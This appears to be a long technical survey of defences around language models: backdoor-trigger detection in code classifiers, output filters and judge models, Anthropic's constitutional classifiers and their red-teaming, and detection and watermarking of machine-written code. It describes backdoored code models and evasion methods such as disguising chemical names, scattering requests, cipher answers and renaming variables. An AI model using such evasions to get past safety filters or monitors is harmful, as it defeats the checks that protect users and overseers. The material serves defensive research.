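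DePA is better at finding the planted code once a program is known to be poisoned, with a precision of 0.85 compared with 0.41 for the best version of ONION. Unlike KillBadCode, it needs only one program at a time, so in principle it could check a finished output. But an attacker can search for dead code that scores as less unusual, and triggers found this way reduced DePA's F1 to 0.19 on one collection.

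### Checking whether a line controls the verdict

Hussain, Rabin and colleagues (2023), in *Occlusion-based Detection of Trojan-triggering Inputs in Large Language Models of Code*, also delete one line at a time, but they don't use perplexity. Their method, OSEQL, filters the input to a code classifier. It runs the suspect classifier on each shortened program and looks for a line whose removal changes the classification. This requires the classifier's scores but not access to its internals.

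One example is a C function that requests memory without checking whether the request succeeded. A poisoned classifier labels the function safe when it contains the unused line `int capacity = 5333;`, but correctly labels it vulnerable when the line is removed. The line looks ordinary, so a fluency score could easily miss it.

OSEQL applies standard statistical tests to the model's scores for all the shortened programs to find outliers. Among the outliers that changed the model's verdict, it picks the one with the largest change in score and passes the removed line to a person to check. This took about 3.5 seconds for programs averaging 55 lines.

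OSEQL's recall was close to 100% in most tests, and it identified the right line in about 98% of poisoned inputs. But it also reported a trigger in 55% of clean inputs in defect detection and 75% in clone detection. If 1% of inputs had a trigger, fewer than 2% of its alarms in defect detection would be real, and a reviewer would have to check more than half of all programs.

Broken syntax caused many of the false alarms. In the C programs, 39% of them were for lines containing only a curly brace. Ignoring those lines raised the average F1 from 74% to 81.9%, on tests where about half the inputs were poisoned. Braces caused hardly any of the false alarms in clone detection, so they can't be the whole explanation. Deleting an important line can also change what a program does, in which case the verdict should change.

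OSEQL also counts a change of verdict in either direction. An attacker who wants vulnerable code to pass needs the verdict "safe", so a defender could ignore lines whose removal changes "vulnerable" to "safe". This would probably avoid some false alarms, but the defender would have to guess the attacker's aim correctly.

The near-perfect recall was measured only on triggers that were single lines of dead code, and only on poisoned inputs that had fooled the model. If an attacker planted the same trigger twice, deleting either copy might leave the model's output unchanged. Triggers made by renaming variables would cause a similar problem, since a variable can appear on many lines.

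### Instructions for customised assistants

A coding assistant can have a backdoor even if nobody has tampered with its training data. Several companies let people customise a general model with instructions that the assistant's users normally don't see, and those instructions can include a hidden rule. In *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) used ONION with CodeGPT to filter such instructions for assistants based on GPT-5.4, and the attacks still succeeded on 50% to 100% of triggered inputs, depending on the task. A hidden rule can consist entirely of ordinary sentences, which contain few outlier words for ONION to delete. CodeGPT may also be poorly suited to scoring English instructions, since it was chosen for its knowledge of code.

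## How do classifiers and judge models screen finished answers?

Harmful text is usually fluent, so a screen for it has to assess what the text means. Developers use rules, trained classifiers or general-purpose language models acting as judges, and many combine them.

Rules take the least computation. A keyword list blocks any answer that contains certain words or patterns, which works well for text with a fixed form, such as credit card numbers, but badly when harm depends on context. A ban on "kill" would block advice on how to kill a frozen computer process, and an attacker can easily avoid a banned word. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a study of filters at the AI company Anthropic, describes attackers who had a model refer to dangerous chemicals as food flavourings.

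Developers train a classifier on labelled examples. An LLM judge needs no such training, because the developer writes the policy into a prompt and asks the model whether an answer breaks it. The two designs overlap, since many classifiers are language models that developers have trained further to screen answers.

### From a policy to a verdict

Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023, is a classifier of this kind. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) started with a policy of six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and other criminal planning. Each category has a written description of what counts as a violation. Some of these descriptions cover much more than which words an answer contains. For example, if a user expresses an intention to self-harm, even a supportive answer breaks the policy unless it points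 to suitable health resources.

The training prompts came from an existing collection of conversations about harmful topics. A Llama model wrote answers to them, some compliant and some refusing, and Meta's in-house testers labelled the prompts and answers separately. The separate labels matter because a harmless question can get a harmful answer. In one example from the paper, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, which is safe, and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo, which falls under criminal planning.

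The finished dataset had 13,997 prompts with their answers, and the team kept a quarter for testing. Only 96 of the answers involved self-harm, so the test set probably contained about 24 of them, too few to measure accuracy well in that category.

Llama Guard classifies an answer by reading the policy and the conversation, then writing "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the categories violated. Its score for the answer is the probability it gives to "unsafe" as the first word, and the developer compares this score with a threshold.

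Because the policy is part of the input, a developer can change it without retraining the model. During training, Inan and colleagues sometimes removed the violated category from an example's policy and changed the label to "safe". This taught the model to apply the policy it is given instead of a fixed definition of harm.

### What happens to a flagged answer

The simplest way to handle a flagged answer is to block it and show a refusal. Redaction removes only the offending part, which works well when an otherwise harmless answer contains a stranger's phone number. It works less well for dangerous instructions, because the remaining steps may still be useful.

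The system can also regenerate a flagged answer, but this gives an attacker another chance. Suppose a prompt produces a harmful answer half the time and the filter flags 90% of those. If the system blocks flagged answers, the attacker succeeds 5% of the time. If it keeps regenerating until an answer passes, the attacker succeeds about 9% of the time.

A second model can also rewrite the answer. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, tested a rewriter called Aligner. It added about 30 seconds per request, compared with 0.8 seconds for Llama Guard, and made some correct answers worse. Hong and colleagues found that some defences turned a safe output into a harmful one.

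Finally, the system can route a suspicious answer to a more accurate filter, a more cautious model or a human reviewer. False alarms then do less harm, because the first filter's decision isn't final.

### Comparing classifiers and judges

Newer versions of Llama Guard are not always more accurate. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, compares several guards with the team's own. The table gives F1 scores, as percentages, for classifying English answers on three of seven tests, and the last column averages all seven.

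| Guard | SafeRLHF | XSTest | Reasoning text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 45.2 | 89.8 | 72.0 | 70.7 |
| Llama Guard 4, 12 billion | 42.5 | 88.9 | 59.3 | 67.5 |
| WildGuard, 7 billion | 64.2 | 94.7 | 71.4 | 79.9 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion, strict mode | 70.5 | 92.1 | 84.0 | 83.6 |

Llama Guard 4 scored lower than its smaller predecessor on six of the seven tests. The biggest drop was on the reasoning that some models write before they answer, which tends to be long and informal.

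The differences between columns partly reflect disagreement about what counts as harmful. A guard that matches one test's policy may look far too strict on another. Qwen3Guard therefore has a third label, "controversial", which strict mode treats as unsafe and loose mode treats as safe. The Qwen Team trained a stricter and a more lenient model and labelled examples controversial where the two models' verdicts differed.

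The published averages for Qwen3Guard use whichever mode scored higher on each test. This makes little difference for answers, where the average is 83.9, compared with 83.6 for strict mode alone. For English prompts, it raises the average from about 86 in either mode to 90.0. PolyGuard, another guard model, scored 87.0 with a single setting, so Qwen3Guard leads on prompts only when the better mode is chosen for each test.

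Xu and colleagues compared automated judges with human labels on jailbreak attempts. The best judge was a group of model instances that assess an answer from different angles and combine their views. Its F1 score was 0.99, and its estimate of the attack success rate differed from the human one by 0.34 points. Llama Guard's F1 score was 0.90 and its estimate differed by 8.33 points, but it was 47 times as fast and used about one eighteenth as many tokens. When a single model was asked for a yes-or-no verdict, its estimate differed by 11.66 points.

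LLM judges' mistakes often came from surface features of the text. The judges treated openings such as "sure" as signs of compliance, or misjudged harmful content in a fictional setting. Attackers use the same features to fool the models being guarded.

These judges were also given the attacker's original request, so they could check whether the answer fulfilled it, while a filter in a real product receives only the disguised version. When Hong and colleagues judged identical outputs again with a different description of the harmful request, the measured attack success changed. An F1 score of 0.99 in an evaluation is therefore weak evidence that the same judge would do as well on live traffic.

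### Do output filters add anything to input filters?

Xu and colleagues also tested five defences against 13 attacks on two open models, Mistral and Llama 3. They measured how much each defence reduced the attack success rate, as a share of the original rate. Averaging their printed results gives the following:

| Defence | What it does | Reduction, Mistral | Reduction, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
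| Hidden State Guard | Checks the model's internal response to the prompt | 88% | 92% |
| Llama Guard | Classifies the prompt | 69% | 58% |
| Aligner | Rewrites the answer | 45% | 39% |

They conclude that filtering prompts works best and that fixing answers afterwards is inefficient. However, the only output defence they tested was Aligner, which rewrites answers. They used Llama Guard to filter prompts, although it can also classify answers. The results therefore provide good evidence against Aligner but little about output classifiers.

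In a test at Anthropic, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*) replayed a sample of prompts that people had written to attack a guarded model. About 14% succeeded against a model with safety training but no filters. An input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The output classifier therefore stopped about three quarters of the attacks that got past the input classifier.

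### Checking an answer as it appears

Most chat services show an answer while the model is still writing it. A filter that needs the whole answer prevents this. At 50 tokens a second, a user would wait 12 seconds, plus the time for the check, to see the first word of a 600-token answer.

A streaming filter checks each token or small batch as it arrives and stops the answer if the score gets too high. By then, the user may have read part of the harmful text. Holding back the latest 25 tokens would delay the stream by only half a second, but if the score took 60 tokens of harmful text to reach the threshold, the user would have seen 35 of them.

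Even a short delay in stopping a flagged answer can matter. During Anthropic's tests, one participant seemed to have defeated the filters completely. The cause was a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

Qwen3Guard has a streaming version that developers can download and run. It adds a small component to the language model that labels each new token as safe, controversial or unsafe. According to the Qwen Team, the streaming version is modestly less accurate than the whole-answer version.

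*NExT-Guard* (2026) compares this guard with two others, SCM and Kelp, and counts an answer as unsafe if a guard triggers at any point. This rule gives long answers more chances of a false alarm, as windowed perplexity filters do with long prompts. A streaming filter therefore needs either a very low error rate per token or a way to ignore brief spikes in the score.

### Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers

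Sharma and colleagues designed their classifiers to stop people from getting detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Their policy, which they call a constitution, lists harmful topics, such as acquiring restricted chemicals, and similar harmless ones, such as school chemistry. The harmless topics help keep the classifiers from blocking everything that mentions chemistry.

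A model without safety training wrote prompts and answers for each topic. Other software then translated and paraphrased them or disguised them with known jailbreak techniques, and the team added ordinary harmless text collected from contractors. The output classifier learned from these examples to predict, after every token, whether the complete answer would be harmful. For an answer of T tokens, its training minimised

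$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} + \sum_{T'=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\bigl(y,\ p(y=1\mid t_1,\dots,t_{T'})\bigr)$$

where y is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. The sum penalises wrong predictions at every position, especially confident ones. The first term keeps the classifier in practice at predicting ordinary text, with λ setting its weight. As training progressed, the team gradually replaced the current prediction with the highest one so far, because a filter can't take back a decision to stop.

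To test an early version, they invited 405 people to find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. They offered up to $15,000 and estimate that about 183 people actively took part, spending more than 3,000 hours in total. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

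That version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which would have made it useless as a product. The team then built a cheaper version that covered only chemical weapons. It reduced jailbreak success from 86% to below 5% and refused an extra 0.38% of conversations, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. This version was tested only against automated attacks, so the strong result against human attackers and the low refusal rate come from different systems.

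Sharma and colleagues also compared the lower-compute version with three LLM judges, each made by giving a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a different prompt. The trained classifiers stopped more attacks than any of the judges, caused fewer extra refusals and used less computation.

### The 2026 revision

Cunningham and colleagues found two weaknesses in the older design, which used separate classifiers for the prompt and the answer. An attacker could scatter a harmful request through harmless material for the model to reassemble, or have the model answer in a code that could be understood only with the prompt. The researchers therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt as the model writes it.

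This made filtering more expensive, so they added a cheaper first stage. It sends suspicious exchanges to a more accurate classifier and never refuses anything itself. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the guarded model's own internal activations:

$$p_t = \sigma(W^{\top}\psi_t + b)$$

Here ψ_t is the list of activations at token t, W and b are learned weights, and σ turns the result into a probability. The model has already calculated the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. By the paper's estimate for an open model, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

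The probe averages its raw scores over neighbouring tokens, so one odd token can't stop an answer. Its training also corrects a problem with the earlier formula. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph, but only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Penalising every position equally pushes the classifier towards a 50% prediction throughout the shared paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each position by

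$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'}\exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}$$

where z̄_t is the smoothed score and τ, normally 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. If three positions score −4, −4 and 3, the third gets 99.8% of the weight. The probe can call the opening harmless at almost no penalty, but a confident false alarm in a harmless answer costs a lot.

In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which combines its own score with the probe's. The table compares the four versions. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

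| System | Computation, relative to older design | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attack attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The new filters use 3.5% of the compute that the older filters used, not 3.5% of the guarded model's. If the older filters added 23.7% to the guarded model's compute, as measured in 2025, the new ones would add less than 1%, though the models have changed since then.

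It is much clearer that the final system uses less compute than that it is more secure. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found between three and four serious vulnerabilities on average. If attempts were independent, there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The final system's apparent advantage over the plain exchange classifier is based on only one vulnerability found in the final system and two in the exchange classifier.

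The paper contrasts the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but in the newer comparison the older design had a rate of only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The rates also include both justified and mistaken refusals. The mistaken refusals probably affect mostly scientists, since the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

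Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. Experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

### Can any filter recognise all harmful answers?

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that no filter can always judge correctly whether an answer is harmful. Part of their argument comes from computability theory. If an answer is a program, its harm depends on what it does when someone runs it, and no procedure can decide this for every program. For instance, a program might delete files only after finishing a long calculation. A filter that was always right would have to determine whether the calculation ever ends, which is undecidable in general.

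Filters for ordinary text have a similar problem with ciphers. If a user asks for an answer in a cipher the filter can't decode, the filter can't tell a harmful answer from a harmless one. It could refuse everything it can't read, but that would also block legitimate uses of encryption.

An attacker can also spread the harm over several answers. Each answer may be harmless and useful to many people, and only the attacker knows how they fit together. An exchange classifier can connect questions within a conversation, but not questions asked from separate accounts.

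These arguments rule out a perfect filter, but a filter can still be useful if it makes attacks slow, unreliable or expensive. Sharma and colleagues trained their input classifier to block attempts to set up a code, which avoids having to decode the answer. Disguises can also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested a model on difficult science questions using two attacks that scatter a request and obscure the answer. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. Since the drop depended on the attack, a better disguise might reduce accuracy very little.

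Sharma and colleagues argue for making misuse harder, using a simple model of a weapons project as a chain of steps. Their most successful tester got detailed answers to six of the ten questions, so they assume a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. If a project has ten independent steps and each needs a detailed answer, the chance of getting all ten is about 0.6%.

The result depends on whether the attacker can recognise a good answer. The chance of completing all ten steps rises to about 52% if the attacker gets three independent attempts at each step and can tell which answers are detailed and correct. Sharma and colleagues are mainly concerned with non-experts, who usually can't check scientific claims. The filter should hinder them far more than it hinders a trained chemist, who can discard bad answers and keep asking.

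## How can one tell that code was written by a language model?

Authorship detectors have uses beyond checking coursework. A company may want to know where code came from before it buys or licenses a program, and a security team may want to review generated code more closely than the rest. *Between Lines of Code* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds that a manager who doesn't know which code a model wrote may assign a bug to the wrong person or overestimate how much work a developer has done.

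Some detectors edit the code slightly and measure how its probability changes. Others have a model rewrite it, and still others compare it with labelled examples. Watermarking instead requires the generator to put a hidden mark in the code while writing it.

### Why text detectors weaken on code

Most detectors for ordinary text rely on a language model giving high probability to the tokens it picks. The simplest treat a high average log-probability, which means a low perplexity, as a sign that a model wrote the text.

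Code has fewer tokens that can reveal its author. In Python, a colon has to follow `def total()`, and it is equally predictable whether a student or a model typed it. Entropy measures how much choice there is at each position:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\log p(v)$$

The sum runs over every token v that could come next, and H is 0 when only one token is possible. *Uncovering LLM-Generated Code* (Ye, Du and colleagues, 2024) estimates that over 70% of code tokens have an entropy below 1, which is less uncertainty than a choice between three equally likely tokens.

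These forced tokens shrink the average difference between machine-written and human code. Suppose machine-written code has an average log-probability 1.0 higher than human code wherever the author has a real choice. If only 30% of the tokens involve a choice, the difference over the whole program is 0.3. An unusual library or an odd task could easily change the average by more than that.

Researchers usually measure these detectors by AUROC, the area under a curve of recall against false-positive rate. It equals the chance that a random machine-written sample scores higher than a random human-written one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Ye and colleagues ran GPTZero, a commercial text detector, on two collections of Python programs, and its average AUROC was 0.55 on one and 0.60 on the other.

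### Editing the code and scoring it again

*DetectGPT* (2023) introduced a perturbation test for text. A model tends to write text that is more probable than its close variants, so almost any small edit lowers the probability. Edits to human text have a smaller effect on average, since a person's wording was not the model's first choice anyway. The detector hides short stretches of the text, has a second model fill the gaps, and repeats this to get many altered copies. Its statistic is the average fall in log-probability:

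$$d(x) = \log p(x) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p(\tilde{x}_i)$$

Here x is the original text and the x̃ᵢ are the k altered copies. A large value of d suggests that a model wrote x. On fake news articles from GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was 0.95, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier method of this kind. This result is dated, since GPT-NeoX is from 2022.

ONION flags a word when removing it makes the text more predictable. DetectGPT instead flags a whole text when almost any edit makes it less predictable, because everything in it already fits well. DetectGPT averages over many random edits, so its result doesn't show which words came from the model.

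DetectGPT needs many runs of the scoring model. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) reduces the computation by comparing each token with the alternatives the model predicts at the same position, instead of rewriting the text.

Shi and colleagues tested DetectGPT on code and found an average AUROC of only 0.64. They attribute this both to the lack of free choices in code and to the edits DetectGPT makes. A model that fills a gap in a program may use the wrong variable name, which breaks the program and makes it less probable no matter who wrote the original.

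To find a safer edit, they first compared 10,000 human-written Python functions with functions that CodeLlama wrote from the same descriptions. The machine-written code used a narrower range of tokens and contained more error handling. The largest difference was in spaces and line breaks, where the log-probability of the machine's code was 1.61 higher than that of human code, compared with 0.83 averaged over all tokens. The model spaced its code more regularly than people, who put in blank lines when they feel like it.

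Their detector, DetectCodeGPT, therefore changes only the layout:

1. Choose at random between adding spaces and adding line breaks.
2. For spaces, pick half of the possible places and insert three on average at each. For line breaks, pick half of the lines and add two on average after each.
3. Repeat this to make 50 altered copies.
4. Score the original and the copies with a language model, and compare.

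The score uses ranks instead of probabilities. A token has rank 1 if the model considered it the most likely next token, rank 2 if it was the second most likely, and so on. If L(x) is the average logarithm of the ranks in program x, the detector calculates

$$\mathrm{NPR}(x) = \frac{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}L(\tilde{x}_i)}{L(x)}$$

A high ratio suggests machine authorship. In an example with invented ranks, two pieces of code have eight tokens each, and one edit adds a run of spaces to each piece. The new token has rank 64, and the rank of the token after it quadruples. The example uses base-2 logarithms to keep the arithmetic simple, since the base cancels out in the ratio.

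| | Ranks before the edit | Average log rank before | Average log rank after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1 | 0.25 | 1.11 | 4.4 |
| Human-written | 1, 2, 4, 1, 8, 2, 1, 2 | 1.00 | 1.78 | 1.8 |

With a threshold of 3, the detector would label both pieces correctly. The edit raised the two averages by similar amounts, 0.86 and 0.78, so subtracting, as DetectGPT does, would hardly have separated them. The ratio separates them because the machine-written code started with a low average.

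This suggests that part of the method's success comes from the original ranks rather than the edits. In the full test, the average log rank alone reached an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.83 for DetectCodeGPT.

That test used Python functions from two public collections, CodeSearchNet and The Stack. Six open models with between 1.3 and 7 billion parameters generated the machine-written code. All six date from 2022 or 2023, so these results also describe older models. DetectCodeGPT had the best score in 20 of 24 combinations of model, collection and temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. Its AUROC averaged about 0.91 at a low temperature and about 0.75 at a high one.

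A detector with an AUROC of 0.83 can still miss most machine-written code if it is set to flag very little human code by mistake. If the scores for human and machine-written code followed bell curves of the same width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of human code would catch only about 16% of machine-written code.

With CodeLlama as the generator, the AUROC rose from 0.65 with 10 copies to 0.88 with 20, then stayed almost the same up to 200. Ten extra samples shouldn't change an average that much, and the paper doesn't explain the jump.

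In most of these tests, the detector scored the code with the same model that wrote it. A teacher rarely knows which model a student used, so Shi and colleagues also tried scoring code with a different model from the one that wrote it. With StarCoder as the scoring model, the AUROC was 0.93 on its own code, 0.92 on WizardCoder's and 0.87 on CodeLlama's. Code from another model, CodeGen2, was harder to detect.

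A more basic problem is that detectors can mistake tidy human code for machine-written code. The DetectCodeGPT paper includes a neatly spaced function written by a person, which DetectCodeGPT and the other detectors in the comparison all labelled as machine-written. Many programmers run an automatic formatter on everything they write, which should remove much of the difference in layout between human and machine code.

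In *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026) also tested DetectCodeGPT, with its default threshold, on eight real open-source projects from 2021 to 2025. The share of code it flagged as machine-written fell over those years, while Google and Microsoft were reporting that models wrote a fifth or more of their code.

Nobody knows who wrote the code in those eight projects, so the fall is hard to interpret. Developers may have used models less, or edited the results more. I think it is more likely that the detector missed more of the code from newer models. *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (2026) is about this kind of decay.

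### Rewriting the code and comparing

Ye and colleagues gave up on token probabilities. They noticed that when a language model rewrites machine-written code, the new version tends to be close to the original, and that human code changes more. Their detector works as follows:

1. Remove comments and blank lines from the program.
2. Ask a language model to explain the program and then rewrite it. Do this several times.
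3. Use a second model to convert the original and each rewrite into a list of numbers that represents the code.
4. Average the similarity between the original and the rewrites, and label the program machine-written if the average is above a threshold.

For m rewrites, with M(x) as the list of numbers for program x, the score is

$$\mathrm{score}(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{M(x)\cdot M(x'_i)}{\lVert M(x)\rVert\,\lVert M(x'_i)\rVert}$$

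Each term is a cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. The second model is GraphCodeBERT, a code model that accounts for how values pass between variables. Ye and colleagues trained it further on about 300,000 pieces of code, without labels for whether a human or a machine wrote them. They ran each piece through the model twice, with different parts of the network randomly switched off each time, and trained the model to place the two results close together and results for other pieces further away.

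The method needs no access to probabilities, so it can use a closed model as the rewriter. The paper tests it on solutions written by CodeLlama, StarChat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to two sets of Python problems, APPS and the easier MBPP. With eight rewrites, the best average AUROC was 0.81 on APPS and 0.82 on MBPP, compared with 0.67 and 0.63 for the best older methods. The paper's reported gains of 20.5% and 29.1% are relative; the AUROC itself rose by about 0.14 and 0.18. These results also count as history, since they predate 2025.

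The human and machine-written solutions in this test were for different problems, and the human ones in APPS were longer, averaging 630 characters against 420 to 458 for the three main generators. A detector could therefore get some of its score from length alone. But when Ye and colleagues grouped the programs by length, their method still performed well in every group, so length can't be the main explanation.

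The choice of rewriter affected the results. CodeLlama was best at detecting its own code. GPT-3.5 was better than StarChat at detecting StarChat's code, probably because StarChat was trained partly on GPT-3.5's answers and oversimplified hard programs when rewriting them.

A student can weaken the test without understanding the program by replacing names in the code with meaningless ones such as `var_1`. When Ye and colleagues did this to half of the names in machine-written code, detection was no better than guessing. The rewriter tends to restore sensible names, so its version no longer resembles the altered program. They suggest having a model restore the names before the detector runs, but leave testing this for later.

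Rewriting also takes more compute than scoring, since eight rewrites mean generating the program eight times. The score kept improving slightly as the number of rewrites increased to 20 or more.

### Classifiers trained on labelled code

A classifier can learn to distinguish human-written code from model-written code by training on examples of both. GPTSniffer, an early one, adapts CodeBERT to label a snippet as written by a person or by ChatGPT. Its training set has 600 snippets of each kind, and its 273 test snippets come from a different source, which makes the test harder and more realistic.

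In *LLMSniffer*, Dihan and Muhtasim (2026) measured GPTSniffer's accuracy on that test as 70%. Shi and colleagues had already found that a version trained on code from their six generators had an average AUROC of 0.65. For one generator, the AUROC was below 0.5 in every test, which means the classifier tended to give human code higher scores for being machine-written than it gave the generator's code.

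LLMSniffer changes GPTSniffer's design in several ways. It uses GraphCodeBERT, deletes all comments, and trains in two stages. The first stage teaches the model to place snippets by the same kind of author close together. For a training batch, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i}\frac{-1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a\neq i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_a/\tau)}$$

where z_i is the list of numbers for snippet i, scaled to length 1, and P(i) is the set of other snippets with the same label. The fraction is large when snippet i is closer to a snippet with its own label than to the rest of the batch. The setting τ is 0.07, so raising a similarity by just 0.1 makes its term about four times as large. That puts strong pressure on the model to separate snippets that look alike but have different labels. In the second stage, a small neural network learns to turn the result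 into a verdict.

| Version | Accuracy on the GPTSniffer test |
|---|---|
| GPTSniffer | 70% |
| GraphCodeBERT, two-stage training, simple final layer | 70% |
| The same with a small neural network at the end and no comments | 78% |

Dihan and Muhtasim's results don't support their claim that the contrastive stage is "the core driver" of the improvement. The version with contrastive training and a simple final layer was no more accurate than GPTSniffer. The last step introduced the neural network and removed the comments at the same time, so the table can't show which change produced the improvement.

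On a second dataset, Whodunit, LLMSniffer's accuracy was 94.65%, compared with 91% for an older classifier that uses 140 hand-designed features. Whodunit contains Python solutions to programming-contest problems, and the machine-written ones come from GPT-4. Both test sets are small, so the gains are only about 12 programs out of 318 on Whodunit and about 22 out of 273 on GPTSniffer's test.

Deleting comments removes evidence about who wrote the code, since Shi and colleagues found that comments differed between people and CodeLlama almost as much as whitespace did. But comments are the easiest part of a program for a student to delete or rewrite, and a classifier that depends on them may fail on code that has none. Dihan and Muhtasim accept the loss of evidence in the hope of a more general detector. They also warn against using LLMSniffer as the only basis for a decision about a student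 or developer.

Other detectors use patterns that averaging over tokens would hide. *CodeVision* (2025) arranges the token probabilities in two dimensions, following the layout of the code, and feeds them to a model designed for images. This arrangement preserves indentation and the position of brackets.

*CodeRipple*, presented at the ACL computational linguistics conference in 2026, uses wavelets. A wavelet transform splits a series of numbers into short and long patterns and records where each occurs. Applied to token probabilities, for instance, it could distinguish one surprising name from a long stretch of unusually predictable code, even if both had the same effect on the average.

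### A shared test for trained detectors

Small datasets with a single generator make it hard to know how well a classifier will do on other code. *CoDet-M4* (2025) covers several programming languages, generators and kinds of code. SemEval, a yearly series of competitions in language processing, made the detection of machine-written code Task 13 of its 2026 competition.

The task has three parts. The first is to determine whether a person or a model wrote a piece of code, and the second is to determine which family of models wrote it. The third includes code that people and models wrote together, and machine-written code that someone has altered to hide its origin.

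For the first part, entrants had 500,000 training samples, about 238,000 written by humans and 262,000 by machines. *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) describes these as solutions to algorithmic problems in C++, Python and Java, with over 90% in Python. The 500,000 test samples also included five languages absent from the training data, such as Go and JavaScript, and code from research and commercial software. A detector that had learned only what Python exercises look like would therefore do badly.

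Chauhan and Nur (2026), in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, show how large the effect can be. They trained UniXcoder, another code model, and took several steps to stop it relying on superficial clues. These included replacing the names in each program with placeholders and penalising the model when its prediction changed, and randomly removing tokens during training. The system's macro-F1 score, which averages the F1 for each label with equal weight, still fell from 0.993 on the validation data to 0.845 on the test data.

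The difficulty in the second part is that human code makes up 88.4% of the samples, while the rest come from ten families of models. Chauhan and Nur found that ordinary training produced an accuracy of 88.4% but a macro-F1 of only 0.086, almost exactly the scores of a system that labels everything as human. Such a system would have an F1 of 0.94 for human code and 0 for each of the ten families, for an average of 0.085.

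In *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026) entered all three parts of the task with a text detector they had adapted to code by changing the underlying model. They describe their results as competitive but well behind the top systems. Everyone had the same training data, so the gap suggests that detector design still matters a great deal.

### Marking code as the model writes it

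A watermark is a detectable pattern that software deliberately adds to a model's output during generation. In a common scheme for text, which Ji and colleagues summarise, the software uses the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then makes the green tokens somewhat more likely. Readers don't notice the change, but anyone who can recreate the lists can check for the watermark by counting the green tokens.

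The usual way to add the bias is to multiply the odds of each green token by e^δ. If green and red tokens are equally likely at some position and δ is 2, the chance of a green token rises from 50% to about 88%. To test a text of T tokens, of which G are green, the checker calculates

$$z = \frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

where γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. This is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what unmarked text would have on average.

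Code leaves little room for the bias to change which token is chosen. If a colon has a probability of 0.999 and is on the red list, its probability is still about 0.993 after the bias. A much stronger bias would eventually force a green token into that position and break the program.

SWEET, a method that Lee, Hong and colleagues proposed in *Who Wrote this Code?* (2023), deals with this by marking only uncertain tokens. It favours green tokens at positions where the entropy is above a threshold and leaves the probabilities unchanged elsewhere. The checker also ignores the low-entropy tokens.

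Leaving forced tokens out of the count makes the watermark much easier to detect. Suppose a program has 100 tokens, of which 70 are forced and 30 are free, half the vocabulary is green, and δ is 2. About 35 of the forced tokens will be green by chance, and the bias will raise the number of green free tokens to about 26.4. Counting all 100 tokens gives a z of about 2.3, which unmarked code would reach roughly once in 90 programs. Counting only the 30 free tokens gives a z of about 4.2, which unmarked code would reach less than once in 10,000.

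SWEET can only mark tokens where the model has a real choice. A function of 20 tokens might have only six such free tokens, and all six would be green by chance in one unmarked function out of 64. If the entropy threshold is too high, too few tokens are marked, and if it is too low, forced tokens dilute the count again. The checker also needs a language model to recalculate the entropies, usually without the prompt that produced the code, so it may not select exactly the same tokens as the generator.

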